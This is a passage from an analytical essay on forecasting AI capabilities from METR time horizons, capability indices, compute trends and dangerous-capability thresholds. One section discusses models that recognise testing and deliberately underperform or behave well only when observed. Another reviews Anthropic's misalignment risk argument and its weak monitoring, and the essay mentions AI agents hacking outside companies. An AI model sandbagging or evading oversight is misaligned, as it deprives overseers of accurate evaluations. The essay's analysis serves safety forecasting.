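One objection is that equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time humans need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Time horizons passed through this easier range as they rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, so some of that growth may have required little improvement in ability. The rise from one hour to 27 hours is outside this range and needs another explanation.

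The enlarged set also has only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that long tasks are expensive to time. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Errors in the human task times affect the trend's slope less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for these errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move a forecast date by about four months at the recent pace. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those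 tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower.

The most consequential objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored most of them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The models' success rate fell by about eight percentage points with each extra point of messiness. METR replies that progress was no slower on messy tasks. For tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the beginning of 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence against a plateau within the range tested, but that range does not include work as messy as research.

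How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the project well might finish it in 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

Automated grading can accept work that an employer would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

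METR has since added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. They also find that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

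Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real-world ability would trail the benchmark trend by five doublings, or about 18 months, but grow at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and if that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, though, and some internal requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete.

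### Capability indices

An index can measure AI capability by combining many benchmarks, without timing people on tasks. According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen tests and uses at least four scores per model, so it can keep ranking models after any one test becomes too easy. On the index's arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

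The best score on this index has risen linearly in recent years. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the rate at 15.5 points a year since the beginning of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. This is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. If the index gains 15 points a year while horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. There is no definite answer to whether AI progress is linear or exponential because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

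Changes in pace are easier to compare. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began doubling 40% faster that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's count, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models.

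The speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures and found it in three, all of which focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which was too little for a reliable test.

The index may have started rising faster again in 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the website Globaia lists a more recent record of 174, which implies a rise of at least 19 points a year. But the 90% interval for Gemini's score extended up to 158, and a starting score of 158 would give a rate close to the old one.

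Developers' own indices also cover models that the public cannot use. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

METR found a break in the trend at Anthropic, where progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The shape of the break is less certain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Forecasts based on the two readings diverge over time because a steeper slope adds to progress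 every year, while a jump adds to it only once.

Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The results from Anthropic and DeepMind do not contradict each other, because the companies use different indices and may be progressing at different rates.

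### Compute, power and money

Globaia estimates that AI compute grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. Growth was faster between 2012 and 2018, when training compute doubled every 3.4 months, according to an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that Kwa and colleagues cite. If growth has averaged fivefold a year since then, a forecast that extended the earlier rate would now be about 800 times too high.

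Epoch AI's figures for power and chip efficiency account for part of the fivefold growth.

| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | × 2 |
| Operations per unit of energy | × 1.4 |
| The remainder, such as longer training or less precise arithmetic | × 1.8 |
| Total | × 5 |

None of these trends can continue indefinitely. Power use that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so a developer now using 100 megawatts (an invented figure) would need 100 gigawatts, about the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. If longer training supplied all the remaining growth in compute, a 100-day run would become a 583-day run within three years. Spending has a similar limit. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. Fivefold growth in compute a year then requires spending to rise about 3.6-fold a year, and five years after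 a $1 billion training run, the next would cost about $580 billion.

By a rough calculation, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year if power, spending and training time stopped growing and only chip efficiency improved. If time horizons depended on compute alone, their doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to about 17, and going from 27 hours to a working month would take nearly four years instead of 9.5 months. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because better methods, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' way of splitting a compute budget, also lengthen time horizons. But compute, algorithms and spending have all grown together, so we cannot tell from the past trend how much each contributed.

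Shifting compute between uses can also steepen a trend temporarily. The essay *METR Time Horizons* observed in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then make up a sizable part of compute spending. Raising its share of a fixed budget from 1% to 50% gives it 50 times as much compute, but nobody can repeat that increase. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

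### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares five forecasts with what followed. The first two start from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and apply doubling times from Kwa and colleagues over the next 20 months.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Trend for 2019–2025, doubling every 212 days | 7 hours in November 2026 | 27 hours |
| Trend for 2024 models only, doubling every 104 days | 58 hours in November 2026 | 27 hours |
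| A jump from larger reinforcement learning runs | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| A personal forecast from early 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |

The long-run trend gave a forecast almost four times too low. The 95% interval for its doubling time implied a forecast of only 5 to 12 hours, because the interval accounted for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a change in the slope. The trend for 2024 alone gave a forecast about twice the actual result. Kwa and colleagues had measured both trends and sensibly warned against extrapolating from such a short period, but the 2024 trend turned out closer. The tasks have changed since then, so the sizes of these errors are approximate.

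AI progress in 2025 was slower than some had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would bring eight-hour time horizons by that August, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. Commenters in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that SWE-bench scores were also behind the projections in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The best score had risen about 11 points since the scenario came out, roughly half the projected gain.

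*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the early 2026 forecast as having a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A month later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and the forecaster decided the median had been too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, but it comes from harder tasks than those the forecast covered.

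*AI 2027* predicted some advances too early and others too late. Naam calculates that its predicted time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. But Mowshowitz notes that the speed-up METR found in Anthropic's progress came several months earlier than in the scenario. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new dates depend heavily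 on whether that estimate is right and applies elsewhere.

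## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from these trends

Governments and AI developers want a warning before a model gains a dangerous capability, an ability that could enable severe harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons or autonomous AI research. To give one, a forecaster has to choose the harmful ability, find a measurable proxy for it, fit a trend to the proxy, decide what level would be dangerous, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. If the proxy is a time horizon h that doubles every T months, the last step is

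months until crossing = T·log₂(h*/h)

where h* is the dangerous level. Take the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, and suppose that danger begins at one working month, or 167 hours. The table shows how the date moves if some of these figures are wrong.

| Assumption | Months until crossing |
|---|---|
| All figures correct | 9.5 |
| Doubling time is 4.7 months | 12.4 |
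| Danger begins at four working months | 16.7 |
| Danger begins at a quarter of a month | 2.3 |
| Tests understate today's horizon fourfold | 2.3 |
| Both of the last two | Crossed 5 months ago |

A fourfold error in the dangerous level moves the forecast date by more than seven months, while using the longer doubling time moves it by only three months. More data can improve the estimate of the doubling time, but no trend shows what length of task a model must be able to complete to be dangerous. The formula also assumes that the proxy keeps pace with the harmful ability.

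### A forecast checked against later models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), a team partly from the AI safety group Apollo Research, forecast how well the best models would do as agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own. We can now check the forecasts, which they published in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used a logistic curve to turn it into a score. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, or a single number summarising a model's results on several benchmarks.

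In hindcasts on 38 models, the most accurate method used a model's release date to predict the benchmark summary, then used the summary to predict the score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when Elo replaced the benchmark summary and 12.5 when the score was predicted directly from the date. Some of the hindcasts looked only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence about forecasts for the following year. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating.

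One forecast was for models in a simple setup, and the other was for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts. The table compares both with the results of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% | 89% |

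The software score comes from *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025), and the cybersecurity score, on Cybench, comes from Anthropic's own tests. The forecast for the better setup was 6 points too high for software and 23 points too low for cybersecurity.

The forecast dates were also about right for SWE-bench Verified but too late for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that spring. They expected 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. In February 2026, ten months before the central forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic gave it. Cybench has 40 challenges, but the model would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five.

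Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from models built before reasoning models became common. They also noted that developers had put much less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. A trend fitted to low-effort results will probably underestimate scores once developers try harder.

The software forecast was accurate, but someone who correctly predicts a benchmark score can still be far too optimistic about how well models repair unfamiliar software. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent models from benefiting from leaked answers. Harder problems on the newer test may explain part of that gap.

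### Forecasting rare failures

Developers cannot tell from trends across models how often a particular model will give dangerous help. Ordinary testing is also poor at finding rare failures. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service handling a billion queries a day would give three million harmful answers daily.

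Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. Instead of recording whether one answer was harmful, they estimate the probability p that the query produces a harmful answer, even when p is tiny. They then convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, and spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The highest score among n queries therefore grows with the logarithm of n:

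ψ_max ≈ c + d·ln n

Converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

−ln p_max ≈ k·n^(−d), where k = e^(−c)

The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest-scoring queries in a small test. The table uses invented figures for the first two rows and extends the law to the others.

| Number of queries | −ln p_max | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
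| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, yet the pattern already suggests that some query would get a harmful answer once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated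 the risk, which is the worse error for a safety warning, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts assume that later users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. A determined attacker who learns from each refusal would break that assumption. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a chosen harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful help. The method extrapolates over the number of queries, not over time, so a developer who trains a new model has to measure again.

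### Cyber and biological trends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It uses 80% reliability, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years remain comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the doubling time was estimated at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

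AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 4.9 doublings longer, so it would have arrived at about the start of 2029 at the November rate, or in autumn 2027 at the February rate. But by mid-2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and they may be easier than their estimated lengths suggest, because AISI had timed human experts on them only a handful of times. Even so, the forecast based on the February rate was probably more than a year late.

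AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out single models, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Like the interval around METR's long-run trend, this check does not account for the possibility that the slope will change.

It is still unclear whether the slope changed or progress jumped once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, which would fit a single jump. But a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to raise its score, so the benchmarks may not capture further gains.

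Success on these tasks also falls short of carrying out a real attack. AISI runs larger simulations in which a model must take over a small company network. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten. Both networks were undefended, and AISI had given the model initial access.

Forecasters have less to extrapolate from in biology, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier to test than making one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did find rapid improvement in every domain it tested, including biology and chemistry. But in the system card, or safety report, for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says its tests can't easily measure obstacles such as the need for practical laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

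Anthropic's results varied widely between biological tasks. Mythos Preview nearly matched leading experts at modelling and designing biological sequences. But when biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, every plan had critical shortcomings, while specialists could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Averaging such results into one trend would hide the step that currently limits people. Trials with human participants are more informative, but they take so long that researchers collect few data points before the models change.

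### What weak tests hide

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62.2% with the best public setup. They forecast that models would reach 90% in January 2028 with the simple setup and in March 2026, nearly two years earlier, with the best one.

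If tests understate a time horizon by a factor e, the measured trend reaches any given level late by

delay = T·log₂(e)

If tests understate a model's capability by a factor of four, the model crosses the threshold two doublings before the tests show it. That is about seven months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 16 months at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months.

A constant understatement of capabilities shifts the trend without changing its slope, but one that grows over time also makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, so its fixed token limit probably understates the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones. But without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

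Better elicitation can create a false break in the other direction. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the group improved its tools and raised its token limits, even though the models had not changed. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and left the older results out of its main chart, which keeps readers from mistaking better testing for faster progress.

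Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. If a model deliberately underperformed, the measured capability trend would be too low, and if it behaved well only under observation, safety tests would be too reassuring. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it warned that such awareness might have weakened the results. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Such evidence arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model.

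### Thresholds in law and company policy

Some laws use training compute as a proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training compute has a practical advantage over test scores because a developer knows it roughly before training begins and it does not depend on how the model behaves during testing.

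The ability that developers can get from a fixed amount of compute keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a model trained with just under a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations could do what once required nearly 9 × 10²⁵. The law would not cover that model, but it would still cover older, less capable models above the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses when answering.

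Critics conclude that such thresholds regulate the wrong thing. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. This is a strong objection to using compute to decide which models are dangerous, but a weaker one to using it to decide which developers must run tests. A mistake in the latter case leads to some unnecessary testing, provided that regulators can also act on dangerous models below the threshold.

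Developers' policies use capability thresholds instead. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and another for models that could help expert teams create new ones. Earlier versions tied each threshold to a required level of protection. Since February 2026, the policy has put more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports, the second of which covers February to July 2026. Anthropic must publish an update between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model.

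A safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers action and the level that would be dangerous. It has to cover growth until the next test, the time needed to respond, and any understatement by the tests:

trigger level = h*/(e·2^((test interval + response time)/T))

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, tests run every six months, new safeguards take three months, and tests understate the horizon fourfold. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer should start work on safeguards when the measured horizon reaches about 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, that trigger could be 17 hours. A developer that set its trigger using the older, slower trend would therefore act too late after a speed-up, even if it followed its policy exactly.

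Another objection is that a company can change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A change may be justified, since Anthropic has explained that its old wording on new weapons, read literally, would already have applied to many models. But once the definition changes, nobody can check a forecast of when models would reach the old threshold. The same problem arose when people applied the name "Moore's law" to new quantities.

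Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily stop a model's release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #181* reports that a wide release was still on track.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, prefer defences against specific risks to general attempts to hold back capable models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that AI agents' recent hacking of outside companies became public while such agents were still far from causing serious harm. If small incidents reliably come first, society can respond to them without a precise forecast. That requires enough time between the first incidents and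 the serious ones. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, which makes it harder to be sure there will be enough time.

### When safety rests on limited ability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is well behaved, because safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or because it is not yet able to do much harm. The last argument stops working as models improve, so how long a developer can rely on it depends on how fast capabilities grow.

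Anthropic's August 2026 report used all three to argue that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

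The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR published the review in October. At the recent pace, time horizons would have grown by nearly 80% in the three months since July, so a conclusion about July's models offered limited reassurance about October's.

It is also hard to find a model's limits with these tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the existing trend. Relying on a trend is reasonable when better tests do not exist, but it is least reliable just after the trend breaks upward. Anthropic had already found that Mythos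 Preview's gains were above its earlier trend, and its Risk Report lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its argument.

Outside reviewers may take months to recognise that a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came almost four months after that date, or about one doubling. An early warning threshold is meant to leave room for this kind of delay, so the finding does not show that anyone was in danger, though it does show how much of that room slow assessment can use up.

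### Late and early warnings

A late warning leaves people exposed to a dangerous model before safeguards are ready. An early one needlessly deprives developers of revenue, researchers of useful tools, and security teams of help in finding weaknesses before attackers do. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to act on a real one.

The damage from each kind of mistake determines how much certainty to require. Suppose a month without safeguards on a dangerous model does 50 times as much expected damage as a month of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are then worth having once the chance of danger passes about 2%. If the error in the forecast date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, the chance passes 2% about a year before the central forecast date. Waiting for the central date treats the two mistakes as equally damaging.

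The evidence needed for a decision also depends on how easily the decision can be undone. A company can quickly lift limits on who may use a model, so weak evidence can justify imposing them. But it cannot recall a model once it has made it available for download. A long ban on research needs stronger evidence than temporary access limits, because lost research time is also hard to recover.

Even a correct warning about cyberattack capabilities leaves little time to act. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best downloadable models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, software companies and hospitals therefore have roughly four to seven months to fix their weaknesses before a downloadable model, which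 no company controls, has it too. The seven-month delay from a fourfold elicitation error would use up all of that time.

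## Whether AI scaling should be expected to outlast older laws

The record of older technology laws is a good guide to AI only if AI scaling resembles them. Scaling laws look sturdier than cost curves or chip trends in some ways and more fragile in others. AI could also speed up its own development, which would break the trends by making progress faster.

### Evidence from experiments

Researchers can vary a model's size and data separately, so they don't have to ask whether falling loss caused the extra compute. Nordhaus raised a similar question about production, asking whether falling costs had caused it to increase.

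Experiments also make forecasts more accurate, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Marin's best forecast had an error of 0.2% in loss, which is equivalent to an error of about 11% in compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula. That forecast extrapolated to 300 times more compute, or about three and a half years of growth at fivefold a year. Over that period, the error formula from Nagy and colleagues gives a typical error of about 18% for the cost of older technologies. Marin's 11% is better, but it comes from a single successful forecast, and the training method stayed the same throughout.

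Scaling laws cover an unusually wide range of inputs. In the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, compute varied by more than six orders of magnitude. Loss varied much less, because with the study's exponent of 0.057, a millionfold increase in compute reduces loss by a factor of only 2.2.

### The data-manifold account

A theory of why a law holds might also show where it will stop. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, begin with the problem of approximating a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. A model divides this space into small cubes with sides of length s, which takes

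N = s^(−d)

cubes. If the model stores one number for each cube, its typical error is proportional to s and its squared error to s². If it fits a sloping surface in each cube, as many neural networks roughly do, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss above the floor follows

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Text and images have thousands of dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network keeps only those that matter for its task. These form a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. Halving the side of every cube reduces the loss 16-fold but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is about a thousand times as many if d is 10 and about 10¹⁵ times if d is 50. A large d would explain both why loss falls so slowly and why the trend lasts so long.

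Under this account, the power law ends when the model runs out of data or when its loss reaches the floor set by randomness in the text. It could also bend earlier if the manifold is thin in some directions, like a pancake. The thickness, w, has little effect on the loss of small models, so their results would not reveal it. Once the cubes into which a model divides the manifold are about w wide, at roughly N = w^(−d), the model has to divide the thin directions too, so d rises and progress slows.

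Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training small networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last layer, and it matched 4/α almost exactly, where α is the measured exponent. They also measured the model size at which loss reached a fixed low level, which they used as a stand-in for the floor. The logarithm of that size grew roughly in proportion to d, as the theory predicted. They did not test the pancake case.

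The theory did much worse on language models. An α of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is strictly consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit for α. But a d of 90 gives a lower limit of 0.044, which is too loose for forecasting. A model a thousand times larger would have 26% less loss with an exponent of 0.044 and 41% less with the measured 0.076. The value of 0.076 also comes from a formula without the floor that the theory requires. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a floor, but its exponent of 0.348 implies a d of about 11, which is even further from 90.

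### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, each of which a model has either learned or not. They rank the skills by how often text requires them and suppose that the k-th is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on the rest, so

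loss above the floor ∝ sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ∝ n^(−α), approximately

If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If a model also has to see a skill a certain number of times before learning it, a skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as much text to learn. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training text, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

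The account explains how loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 had an odd or even sum. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the total loss followed a power law.

The results were less clear for language models. On most tokens, loss fell at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. Six models in the Pythia family followed a power law, but the seventh and largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not, and the researchers left it out of their fit.

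The predicted relation between the two exponents also fits poorly. If α is 0.348, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponent for data should be 0.258, but the measured value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival model in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. In this model, the exponents for model size and training length are equal, which is closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling.

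If Michaud and colleagues are right, the loss curve will bend where the frequencies of the skills left to learn stop following a power law, or where those skills start to need more parameters. They tentatively found that the frequencies of skills in existing language models matched the observed scaling exponent. Predicting a bend would require knowing the frequencies of skills that no model has learned yet.

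### How much the theories add

Other researchers trace scaling to different causes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on random walks through networks of points and found scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure. A power law in skill frequencies therefore cannot be the only possible cause. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling from a power law in how the information in a text grows with its length, but does not explain why language has that property.

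In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents of any modern language model. Their theory predicts them when data are the limiting factor, using two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much additional context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Its predictions closely matched results from models trained on two text collections.

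*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) suggests that the exponents are fixed at about one third, and that better designs or data change only the constants that multiply each term. If so, new methods would shift the curve without changing its slope, which would make forecasting much easier. The refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are close to one third, but the paper presents the idea as a hypothesis that has not been fully verified.

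Even Dennard's theory of transistor scaling, which followed from known physics, did not predict when the slowdown would come. Theories of neural scaling make it more likely that the power law is real within the range researchers have tested, but they do not yet predict the size at which it will bend.

### Rising costs, data and methods

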